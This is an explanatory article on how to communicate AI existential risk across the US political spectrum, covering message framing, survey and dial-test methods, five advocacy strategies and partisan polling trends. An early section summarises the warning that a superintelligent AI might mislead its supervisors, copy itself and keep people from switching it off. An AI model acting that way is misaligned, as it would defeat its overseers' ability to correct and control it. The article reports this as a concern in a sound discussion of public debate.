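# Communicating AI existential risk across the political spectrum: wording, messengers and moral appeals

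## What an AI risk message consists of and how its effect is measured

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Researchers, campaigners and some of the people who build the technology have tried for years to warn the public about it. They disagree about how to word the warning, who should deliver it and what it should ask for. Politics makes these questions harder to settle, because a phrase or speaker that persuades one side may put off the other. Most of the research comes from the United States, so the sides are usually Democrats and Republicans, or liberals and conservatives.

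### The claim

People who give the warning start by saying that the leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. They add that nobody yet has a dependable way to control such a system. It might mislead the people supervising it, make copies of itself and keep anyone from switching it off. It might also take over the work of improving AI and go faster than people could check. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes both this fear and a different one, that people will use powerful AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, which would not require humans to lose control of the AI.

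Some of the people who make this claim work for AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI developer Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of its rival OpenAI, wrote that if developers build superintelligence without better methods, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Others reject the warning outright, including a Pentagon official who called it a doom loop that same week, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

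The claim was not new in 2023, but it drew wide attention on 30 May of that year, when the Center for AI Safety, a small nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) in the New York Times. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for pioneering neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders were absent.

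The center deliberately kept the letter to 22 words. Dan Hendrycks, its director, told Roose that a short statement could unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and the remedies, and that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. He also called the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private.

The claim reappeared in a very different form in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, used a post on X to accuse the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios counted over 110 million views, and a day later Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the figure at 142 million.

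### The parts that can change

AI risk messages can vary in the harm they name, their wording, the speaker (whom researchers call the "messenger"), the moral appeal and the action they request. Because the speaker is part of the message, a committee of scientists and an angry former employee can make much the same claim and still send different messages. The harm might be extinction, lost jobs or damage to children, and the aspect of the issue that a message emphasizes this way is called its frame. The moral appeal is the reason the audience ought to care, such as fairness, loyalty to country or protecting one's family.

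The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, organised a statement in October 2025 that is useful to compare with the 2023 sentence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the statement's text and signers.

| Part | May 2023 sentence | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Extinction | None directly; the text implies superintelligence that nobody can control |
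| Words | Technical and mild: "mitigating", "societal-scale" | Blunt: "prohibition", "superintelligence" |
| Speaker | Mainly AI scientists and company heads | Celebrities, conservative commentators, former security officials, Nobel laureates |
| Moral appeal | A shared global duty, barely spelled out | The public's right to a say |
| Action requested | None beyond treating the risk as a priority | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public backs it |

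If the second statement had been more popular with conservatives, the cause might have been Steve Bannon's signature, the demand for public consent, the plain word "prohibition", or two and a half years of news about AI. Nobody could tell which from the two statements alone, because every part changed at once. Researchers therefore build tests that change one part and keep the others the same. Even then, the parts are hard to separate, because a message about children suggests a different remedy from one about extinction, and some sentences sound odd from anyone but a scientist.

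### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read a message about AI risk or to join a control group that reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups similar in party, age and prior worry, so researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the message if it is larger than chance would produce.

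Chance alone can produce much of the measured difference between groups. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion split near the middle, the measured difference can be more than four percentage points above or below the true one. Detecting that a message moves Democrats six points more than Republicans takes about four times as many people as detecting that it moves the whole sample by six points. Many studies report differences between parties even though they are only large enough to detect an effect on the whole sample.

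Comparing a message with a control group shows whether it persuades at all, while comparing it with another message shows only which of the two persuades more. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies that compared messages with each other, covering 30 choices such as whether to tell a story or to stress losses over gains. The form that did better on average typically had a small advantage, a correlation of about 0.10, where zero would mean no advantage. The likely results of a new study ranged from an advantage for that form to a disadvantage. Two messages can both work well and differ very little, so these findings do not mean that persuasion fails. But they are a reason to doubt claims that one word will transform the public's response to AI.

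Most survey experiments measure answers given minutes after participants read a text they were paid to read. Outside the survey, people may scroll past the same message, hear the opposite an hour later, or forget it within days.

A message's effect is harder to measure without a control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. The answers did change, but these people had chosen to attend, and they were asked the same question again straight after a speaker had pressed one answer on them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge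 that some may have felt obliged to agree. There was also little room to persuade them that the risk should be a global priority, since 93% agreed with the 2023 sentence before the talk.

### Rankings and dial tests

Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, is an efficient way to compare many messages. Respondents see a small set and pick the most and the least compelling. According to JMP's *MaxDiff Design* (2025), a guide to statistical software, the method's advantage is that people have to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important. If someone shown messages A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, those two choices settle five of the six possible pairings, all but B against C. In a test of AI messages, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, gave each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four drawn from 18 messages,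 so a typical respondent saw each message three or four times.

The simplest scoring method gives a message a point each time someone picks it as best and subtracts a point each time someone picks it as worst. The scores across the whole list always add up to zero, however good or bad the messages are. They therefore rank the 18 messages against each other but don't measure how many of them would change minds.

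A second weakness is that respondents are judging persuasiveness instead of being persuaded, and people judge it poorly. Across 151 pairs of messages on other subjects, the message people rated as more persuasive actually persuaded more in 58% of cases, which is not reliably better than chance. Some researchers still defend such ratings for screening drafts, which seems a fair use if a survey experiment follows.

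In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, which produces a continuous record of their approval. A moderator then asks them about the peaks and drops. No other method is as good at finding the exact sentence at which a conservative group's approval drops, or at discovering that listeners took a phrase to mean something its author didn't intend. But the groups are small, the members hear one another talk, there is no control group, and liking a sentence is not the same as being persuaded by it. The dial tests in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) ran in two rounds. The second round used a new script and followed two or more weeks of AI news, so either the script or the news could have contributed to any warmer response.

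### A worked example

In a hypothetical survey experiment with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 50% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans in the control group say they are concerned about AI. Among those who read the message, the figures are 56% and 50%. The message raised concern by six points in each party, so the gap between them is still six points.

Now keep the Democrats as they are and change only the result for Republicans:

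| Republicans concerned after the message | Effect on Democrats | Effect on Republicans | Gap between parties | Effect on whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +6 | +6 | 6 | +6 |
| 44% | +6 | 0 | 12 | +3 |
| 40% | +6 | −4 | 16 | +1 |

Only the fall to 40% is a backfire, meaning that the message moved its audience away from the position it argues for. A message that leaves Republicans at 44% doubles the gap without changing their views. In the last column, a message that repels Republicans still shows a small overall gain, so anyone who reads only the overall result would miss the backfire.

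Narrowing the gap between Democrats and Republicans is a poor goal in itself, because a message could close it without persuading anyone if it lowered the Democratic figure to the Republican level of 44%.

Sample size also affects whether a study can detect backfire. If each group contained 500 Republicans, chance could shift the measured effect on them by about six points either way, so a fall from 44% to 40% would be indistinguishable from no effect. Each group would need nearly 1,200 Republicans for a measured fall of that size to be distinguishable from chance. For this reason, small-sample reports that a message did or did not backfire deserve suspicion.

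### Concern, support, salience and action

The example measured concern, which is only one of the things a campaigner might want to change and is hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out that people asked how "concerned" they are about AI ending the human race may be reporting how likely they think it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. In its own US poll that April, it therefore asked about likelihood and worry separately. An estimated 22% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects.

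The form of the answer also matters. In a second US poll, conducted days after the Center for AI Safety's statement, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked respondents to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The mean estimate was 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer about 1%. A campaigner could accurately quote the mean and a sceptic the most common answer, which would leave opposite impressions of public opinion.

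Policy support, meaning whether people back a particular rule such as a pause or compulsory testing, is separate from concern about the risk. In the June 2023 poll 59% agreed with the statement, but Rethink Priorities warned that agreement might not carry over to specific policies. People can also support a policy without being concerned about catastrophe. In a Politico poll of September 2026, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% of US adults wanted a pause in AI development, while 37% thought AI posed a significant risk of destroying humanity or would almost certainly do so. In the first round of dial tests, Engagious found that participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Careful surveys ask about concern and support separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, has one seven-point question on whether AI is an opportunity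 or a risk to society and another on whether it requires regulation.

Salience is how high people rank an issue relative to other issues, and far fewer people have ranked AI highly than have been concerned about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A message could double the share of voters who think extinction is likely without giving a senator more reason to act, if voters kept choosing candidates based on prices and immigration.

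Action means what people do, such as signing a petition, calling a legislator's office, giving money or changing their vote. Campaigners care about this outcome most but measure it least often, because asking people questions is much easier than observing their behavior. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, but they recorded people's choices between messages on a screen. A stricter test would put a real petition at the end of a survey experiment and count the signatures in each group.

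## Five views on how to talk about AI risk

People who warn about AI hold five broad views on how to talk about its risks: start from everyday harms, say plainly that AI could kill everyone, keep the subject neutral and technical, argue from each side's own values, or condemn the people who build the technology. Few people hold only one of these views. They also have different audiences in mind, so a campaigner trying to draw a crowd outside a company's office and a lobbyist seeking a meeting with a senator may both be right even when their advice is opposite.

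### Start from everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with everyday harms, the ones people meet or expect in their own lives, such as lost jobs, damage to children, scams and loss of privacy. They argue that legislators respond to issues that voters rank highly. When voters rank an issue low, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, which in the United States in 2025 meant a rich industry and an administration keen on fast development. Only public pressure could change that, so they judge a message by whether it gets people to act. They give three psychological reasons why talk of extinction does not.

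People avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a long-running line of psychology research, reminders of death make people anxious, and they cope by holding more tightly to the beliefs and self-image they already have. If so, a message like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would catch people's attention and then lose it. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people who already work on AI safety find this hard to believe because they are unusually able to think about mass death and carry on.

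People also underestimate exponential growth, even when they are well educated and know about the bias. In an old story, a man asks a king for one grain on the first square of a chessboard and twice as many on each square as on the one before. The king agrees without realizing that the last square alone takes more than nine quintillion grains. People who fear that AI will speed up its own improvement expect the same kind of growth. Someone with no feel for it will think a forecast of disaster within a few years is absurd.

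Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and people engage more with information they can connect to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. The nearest thing most people have to an experience of runaway AI is *The Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample in *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did influence public opinion. They answer that its viewers knew the photographs of Hiroshima, and that millions of people then alive remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is a sensible answer, but it makes their argument depend mostly on the lack of experience. If a film full of death influenced opinion, reminders of death are not enough by themselves to make people stop listening. Trippenbach and colleagues also concede that they inferred all three effects from research on other subjects and have no direct experiment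 on AI.

Everyday harms don't face these obstacles. Parents don't need a theory of machine intelligence to understand the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Getting from such cases to superintelligence is harder. Trippenbach and colleagues think anger over these deaths could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and that officials could later use the same powers on far more dangerous systems. They compare this to the way worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single cause, the environment. They don't claim this will happen by itself. Legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public and leave the companies much as they were.

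They argue that strong rules need public pressure, and that talk of harm to jobs and children creates it, unlike talk of extinction, which came last of six themes in their own message test. They say campaigners can turn that pressure into rules that also cover catastrophe if they keep linking those harms to the way companies build AI.

Alex McCoy gives similar advice, based on an argument about power. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, McCoy spoke as head of the left-wing half of a new campaign group called Humans First. McCoy argued that AI companies have money and political influence, which a persuasive cause can't match unless it allies itself with large groups of voters. McCoy expects that Congress will pass something on AI sooner or later, that whoever has organized by then will shape it, and that the people AI is already hurting will fight hardest.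 McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centers "symptoms" of a single problem, which is that a few investors and executives are gathering enormous power and answer to nobody. On this account, people who fear losing control to superintelligence are worried about the same problem.

McCoy's version could hold even if terror management theory were wrong, because it assumes only that people find extinction a weak reason to join a protest, not that they shut out talk of it. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the general public, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that campaigners still have to take "side roads" through children and data centers to reach it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) gives a milder version of the same advice, accepting much of the case about catastrophe but doubting that it makes a good opening.

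A reader who commented on the Transformer essay worried instead that a movement along McCoy's lines could end up belonging to the left. The reader argued that populist conservatives also fear mass unemployment and extinction, and would respond to warnings about both phrased in their own language.

### Say plainly that it could kill everyone

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues that timidity weakens warnings about AI. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he says that listeners quickly notice embarrassment, and that if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, they treat the belief as shameful. Soares sees no reason for shame, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the field's most cited researchers have said that the danger is real.

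Listeners also compare the warning with the request. Someone who believed AI was about to kill everyone would be unlikely to ask for annual reports, so an audience that hears this request concludes that the danger is ordinary. If it also hears about extinction, it may find the mismatch "fishy", as Soares puts it, and suspect the speaker of hiding something. He concludes that hedged warnings are useless at best, because they draw attention to the wrong problem, and have probably done harm.

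Soares's example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. By his account, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged the drafters to write openly about extinction and to ask for rules strict enough to prevent it. One of them, a friend of his, took the veto as a sign that the bill was already slightly too controversial. Soares looked instead at how leading Republicans talked about regulation. Senator Ted Cruz warned of falling behind China, and JD Vance said that rules would protect big technology companies from new competitors. Neither was responding to the claim that everyone might die, and Soares took this to mean that they had not heard it.

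He admits that the episode fits both readings. The two also seem to have wanted different things from the bill. Soares recalls telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he allows that hindsight may have affected his memory. People who agreed on every fact about SB 1047 could still disagree about how to write it if some mainly wanted it to pass and others mainly wanted to advance the debate.

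Soares has more direct support from a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest remark any of them made was that AI might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe humanity out, and that this could start in as little as three years. The advance praise for his book also surprised Soares. He approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. These are anecdotes from an author promoting a book, but he also reports that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

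Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what one believes, whatever the tone. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he approves of telling someone that superintelligence is "your most likely cause of death". He objects when a speaker who mainly fears superintelligence talks only about terrorists making bioweapons, or when a speaker who thinks extinction quite likely argues that even a tiny chance of it deserves attention. The same statements would be fine from someone who believed them. A courageous speaker can also be polite, and might tell a senator that they needn't agree on this to work together on other things.

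The advice is therefore less extreme than the book's title. One reader pointed out that people who think extinction is only a real possibility can say so just as firmly. Another warned that people who have never considered the danger may feel taken for idiots if a speaker treats it as obvious. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe.

Alfour (2026) devised a campaign for ControlAI, a group that briefs British lawmakers on the risk of extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, he gives a simpler reason for speaking plainly. He argues that most voters and policymakers have never heard the warning, so they have never rejected it. In his view, policy organizations never give the warning because they act as though persuasion were the difficulty and guard their respectability. Trippenbach and colleagues see the same public indifference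 but conclude that newspapers and famous scientists have been giving the warning since 2023 and people have not acted on it.

### Keep it neutral and technical

Other people worry less about whether the public believes the warning than about which party it becomes associated with. They draw on the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who distinguish periods when a small set of agencies, committees and interest groups manages an issue in technical language and adjusts the rules gradually from periods when the parties fight over it and policy changes abruptly. A scandal, a new moral story in the press or a social movement can set off such a fight, so a campaign to raise the alarm about AI could too.

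Gun control is their cautionary example. Until the late 1970s, Americans mostly treated it as a question of crime and public safety for officials and experts. Then, at a 1977 convention in Cincinnati, the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, and guns became a matter of party and identity. State laws diverged, and some states now let people carry guns without a permit while others let courts take guns from people who seem dangerous.

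Majorities in both parties still support a few gun rules, such as keeping guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders. So the damage from a party fight over AI depends on how much regulation AI needs. If a few modest rules would be enough, similar ones might survive the fight, but if safety requires strict and lasting limits, a hostile party could undo them whenever it won an election. This should worry Soares more than most people, because he wants the strictest limits.

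The ozone layer is the hopeful precedent. In the 1980s, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying it, industry helped work out the solution, and the issue never became very partisan. Campaigners could describe the damage as both a moral wrong and a technical problem. But scientists could measure the ozone hole, and AI risk has nothing as clear to measure. Supporters of neutrality would partly make up for this with standard tests of AI systems, yearly briefings for both parties, and a confidential database where AI companies report dangerous incidents, modeled on the one American aviation uses.

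They advise campaigners to appeal to concerns that everyone shares, such as the welfare of future generations, and to avoid stories that set socialism against capitalism or Silicon Valley against Washington. Campaigners should gather signatures from both parties and offer early interviews to journalists of different leanings, so that the issue doesn't become tied to one group. They should also keep some distance from AI ethics, the field that studies problems like racial bias in present-day systems, because many Americans see it as left-wing. But they shouldn't attack it, since that would also look like taking a side. The 22-word sentence of 2023 comes close to following this advice, although it mentions extinction.

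Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, goes further and opposes mass campaigning. He told Transformer that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. In his view, the founders would also lose control of the movement. People turn out to support child-safety laws or oppose data centers, and a movement that tries to satisfy all of them becomes an "omnicause" whose members drop extinction risk when bargaining starts. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how little the possible members have in common: Hollywood writers on strike over AI clauses, neighbors of a planned data center, and researchers writing reports on the singularity.

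Trippenbach and colleagues cite Leicht with approval, but they agree with him only that a movement about AI safety alone would do badly. They want a different kind of movement, while he wants none. McCoy calls Leicht's position a kind of "anti-politics" and argues that if experts stay out of the political fight, it will go on between the companies and the populists.

### Argue from each side's own values

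Moral reframing means arguing for a position from values the audience already holds. People who recommend it for AI risk doubt that the usual way of talking about the subject is as neutral as it sounds to those who use it. *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) begins with a survey of alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, and followers of effective altruism, a movement for doing good by calculation that has funded much AI safety work. The two groups overlap, and more than 98% of respondents did not call themselves conservative. AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, published the piece just after Donald Trump's election in November 2024, when Republicans were about to control the federal government.

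AE Studio argues that keeping AI from disempowering humanity is conservative in the most basic sense, because conservatives want to preserve what civilization has built. Conservatives also care about American strength, and an AI that nobody controls would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI would. AE Studio also points to a conservative tradition of facing terrible possibilities calmly, citing Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who insisted on planning for nuclear war while others refused to think about it. An honest speaker can therefore start from what Republicans already believe, without asking them to adopt someone else's politics.

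The company had spent months trying this on congressional staff, think-tank researchers and representatives of the House task force on AI. It found that the order of topics mattered. Its staff first explained the technical basics, including how little anyone understands about what happens inside AI models and how reliably the models improve with more computing power. They then described weak security at the leading AI companies and Chinese theft of their work. They held back their proposals until listeners understood the danger. By then, listeners often had proposals of their own, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute or a larger role for the Pentagon.

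AE Studio presents this as early progress by newcomers to policy. It says the idea that most impressed Republicans was a research program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would fund the kind of work AE Studio does. It acknowledges this financial interest and says it was at first reluctant to raise the idea. The message also uses the race with China to get attention, and may encourage that race.

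Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, used conservative values to argue for nearly the opposite policy. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, whose roughly 1,200 attendees included members of the Trump administration. Miller said that superintelligence would ruin five things his listeners cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He dealt with extinction first and fairly quickly, explaining that many people find it too speculative or distant to worry about. He spent most of the speech on what would happen if humanity survived. He said that companies in the San Francisco Bay Area would choose the values that AI tutors taught children, husbands would no longer be breadwinners, and families would live on welfare. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and superintelligence to a false god.

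Miller then asked for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. He answered the objection that China would build it instead by saying that both countries were racing off the same cliff, and that the Chinese government would lose its power to a superintelligence as surely as the American government would. AE Studio had told a similar audience that safety need not slow progress and would help the United States win. Arguments from conservative values can evidently be used to ask conservatives for different things.

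AE Studio and Miller both insist on sincerity. AE Studio wants more genuine conservatives to explain AI risk, and warns against people who pretend to be conservative. Miller introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. A reader of his speech asked whether he really shared the audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering, and said it was manipulative if he didn't. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he did not object to modest genetic selection. He feared the wish to replace human beings with machines. A speaker who believes several messages can still choose between them to suit the audience. Miller has said that with liberals he would talk about inequality between AI trillionaires and everyone else.

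### Condemn the people who build it

Miller also holds the most combative of the five views. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), he predicted that public disgust would delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any mental task a person can. He added that he would probably go on to recommend such a backlash as a strategy. By 2025 he was recommending it, and he called moral stigma "the main lever of social power" available to people who want AI development to stop.

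In Miller's account, stigma leads people to see a profession's work as evil and to shun anyone connected with it. Researchers leave to avoid the contempt of friends and family. Investors sell, first out of distaste and then because they expect others to sell. Lawyers, banks and chip suppliers refuse to work with the companies. Miller thinks AI researchers are unusually vulnerable to stigma because they are used to admiration and could easily find other well-paid work, whereas scholars in fields that have been controversial for decades have had time to get used to hostility.

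He expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to trigger the backlash. He thought the public would need little preparation after two centuries of stories like *Frankenstein* about people who make artificial beings and regret it.

Miller thinks law depends on stigma. A ban on superintelligence needs police to enforce it against determined and wealthy people, and neighbors and colleagues to report violations, and they will do this only if they believe the ban is right. In his telling, governments could ban chemical weapons because the First World War had made people loathe them, and human cloning because people already found it repugnant. American states legalized cannabis as disapproval of it faded. Miller also thinks stigma can act faster than legislation, since nobody has to wait for an election.

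Miller's remaining argument, about credibility, resembles Soares's point about annual reports. Parents who believe someone is threatening their children do not treat that person as a respected colleague with whom they have a technical disagreement. If campaigners say that AI companies are gambling with every child's life but stay friendly with the people who work there, he expects the public to conclude that the campaigners don't mean it.

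Miller argues that stigma can deprive the industry of people and money, that no ban will hold without it, and that a warning without blame sounds insincere. He rules out violence, which he thinks would make campaigners lose their moral advantage. He would also let AI workers redeem themselves by leaving and telling the public what they had seen. He has been less clear about whom to condemn. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to stigmatizing everyone "associated with" building advanced AI and wanted to stigmatize only those responsible. Miller largely agreed, and exempted people who work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

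### Which views can work together

A speech can cover everyday harms and still warn plainly about extinction. *Announcing Humans in Control* introduces a cross-party group that talks about jobs, data centers, child safety and scams alongside the danger of AI that people can't control. This approach is consistent with Soares's objection to hiding one's real fear, since a speaker who mentions both hides nothing. Sherman, for example, is open about his fear. But the approach is hard to reconcile with the psychology in Trippenbach and colleagues' argument. If a reminder of death makes people stop listening, a paragraph on extinction could spoil a good leaflet about jobs. McCoy's argument about power doesn't conflict with combining the two messages, but it requires the allies to stay together. Hashim, in *AI populism's safety problem*, thinks populism may be the only way to get extinction considered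 at all, but says the foundations of such a coalition "look shaky".

Plain warnings also work well with arguments from an audience's own values. Miller told national conservatives that superintelligence could kill everyone before he mentioned marriage. Plain warnings can also be neutral in tone, as the 2023 sentence was. The request that follows is harder to keep neutral, because someone who believes that only a worldwide ban will work has to ask for one, and a campaign for that will not stay technical for long.

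Neutral language and arguments from each side's values are both meant to win bipartisan support, but the two views differ on whether the same wording can work for everyone. Humans First tried to win over both parties. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, it brought together an ally of Steve Bannon and a veteran of the left-wing Sunrise Movement in New York in March 2026. A month later it announced that it was an organization of "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a founder of the Tea Party movement who had helped organize the rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021.

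Kremer gave a practical reason in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, saying that conservatives and liberals talk to their supporters differently and that an organizer with a formal tie to the other side loses trust. The left-wing half began to form a separate organization, and McCoy left as it did. Joe Allen, the Bannon ally, also left, because he had wanted a group that belonged to neither side. One failed alliance doesn't prove that others will fail. Democrats and Republicans marched together that summer at a protest against a New Jersey data center, and those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

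Condemnation is the hardest of the five views to combine with the others. It fits McCoy's account of unaccountable billionaires fairly well, and Miller himself combined it with conservative values when he asked his audience to call superintelligence evil. But a confidential incident database works only if AI companies trust the people who run it. AE Studio hopes that investors like Marc Andreessen, a prominent opponent of AI regulation, might one day fund alignment research, and campaigners can't court these investors while ostracizing them. Soares's version of courage doesn't extend to condemnation, since he is content to disagree with a senator politely.

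Separate groups could divide the work, with scientists using neutral language while activists do the shaming. This can succeed only if the public sees the groups as separate. Humans First began with a loan from the Center for AI Safety, which has taken money from effective altruist donors. Opponents used that connection to call Humans First a front for effective altruism, even after it had become openly conservative.

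### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about whether campaigners can honestly lead with a worry that isn't their main one, which no survey will settle. Much of the rest is about questions of fact.

| Question | A yes favors | A no favors |
|---|---|---|
| Do most people stop listening when a confident speaker tells them AI could kill everyone? | Everyday harms | Plain warnings |
| Do rules won over jobs and children grow into limits on superintelligence? | Everyday harms | Plain warnings, or Leicht's case against a movement |
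| Can campaigners raise the alarm and still keep the parties from dividing over AI? | Neutral language in public campaigns | Expert work out of public view, or separate appeals to each side |
| When a message suits one side, does the other side hear it and take offense? | Neutral language | Each side's own values |
| Does condemnation hurt AI companies more than it hurts the people condemning them? | Condemnation | Neutral language, or plain warnings without blame |

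The answers may differ by audience. The reaction of a senator who already worries about superintelligence is weak evidence of how a shift worker who has never heard of it would react, so the evidence from Soares's dinner and from Trippenbach and colleagues' message test could both be sound. The answers may also change over time. Miller's critics, including Kaj Sotala, warned that partisan attacks on the industry could push liberals into defending it. The likelihood of that depends partly on whether liberals have already made up their minds.

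Which approach makes sense also depends on how soon superintelligence could arrive and how much governments would have to do about it, and neither question is about communication. Rules that begin with chatbots and children may take years to reach the most dangerous systems, and so may a patient effort to keep experts in charge. Both are too slow for someone who expects superintelligence within three years, as the official at Soares's dinner feared. But someone who expects it in thirty years, and thinks testing and audits would be enough, has good reason to avoid a fight that could turn one party against those measures.

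## Is AI risk already a party question, and do party leaders outweigh wording?

American voters have begun to divide by party over AI. Republicans were the more worried party until 2024, but by the summer of 2026 Democrats were. That autumn, Democrats were also much more likely than Republicans to call human extinction a high risk. Large majorities of both parties still want humans to keep AI under control, so how divided voters look depends a good deal on the question they are asked.

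### How the worried side changed

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people the same question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a charity, pays for most of the center's work. The shares who answered "more concerned than excited" come from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

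| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More worried side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 |

The last row comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which reports a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28. The gap moved by 20 points between 2023 and 2026, and each party accounted for half of that. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed.

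Pew's question doesn't mention extinction, so a parent worried about homework could answer "concerned". The commercial polling company YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned, if at all, they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". That year 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

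Over three years, a three-point lead for conservatives in worry about extinction had become a 17-point lead for liberals. The gap again shifted by 20 points, but this time worry rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one among conservatives.

The two series are compatible. Pew sorts people by party and YouGov by ideology, and a conservative could get used to chatbots at work without changing their opinion about superintelligence. "Concerned" in such polls usually includes both "very" and "somewhat" concerned. When YouGov asked 20,810 adults the same question in an earlier poll, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat, so some of the increase among liberals could be mild unease. Some might also come from people changing how they describe their politics. If worried conservatives stopped calling themselves conservative, the gap would grow without anyone changing their mind about AI.

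### Similar worries, different remedies

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reported the results by 2024 presidential vote and emphasized how closely the two sides agreed.

| Answer | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk that it will | 17% | 26% |
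| Moderate risk that it will | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 40% | 28% |

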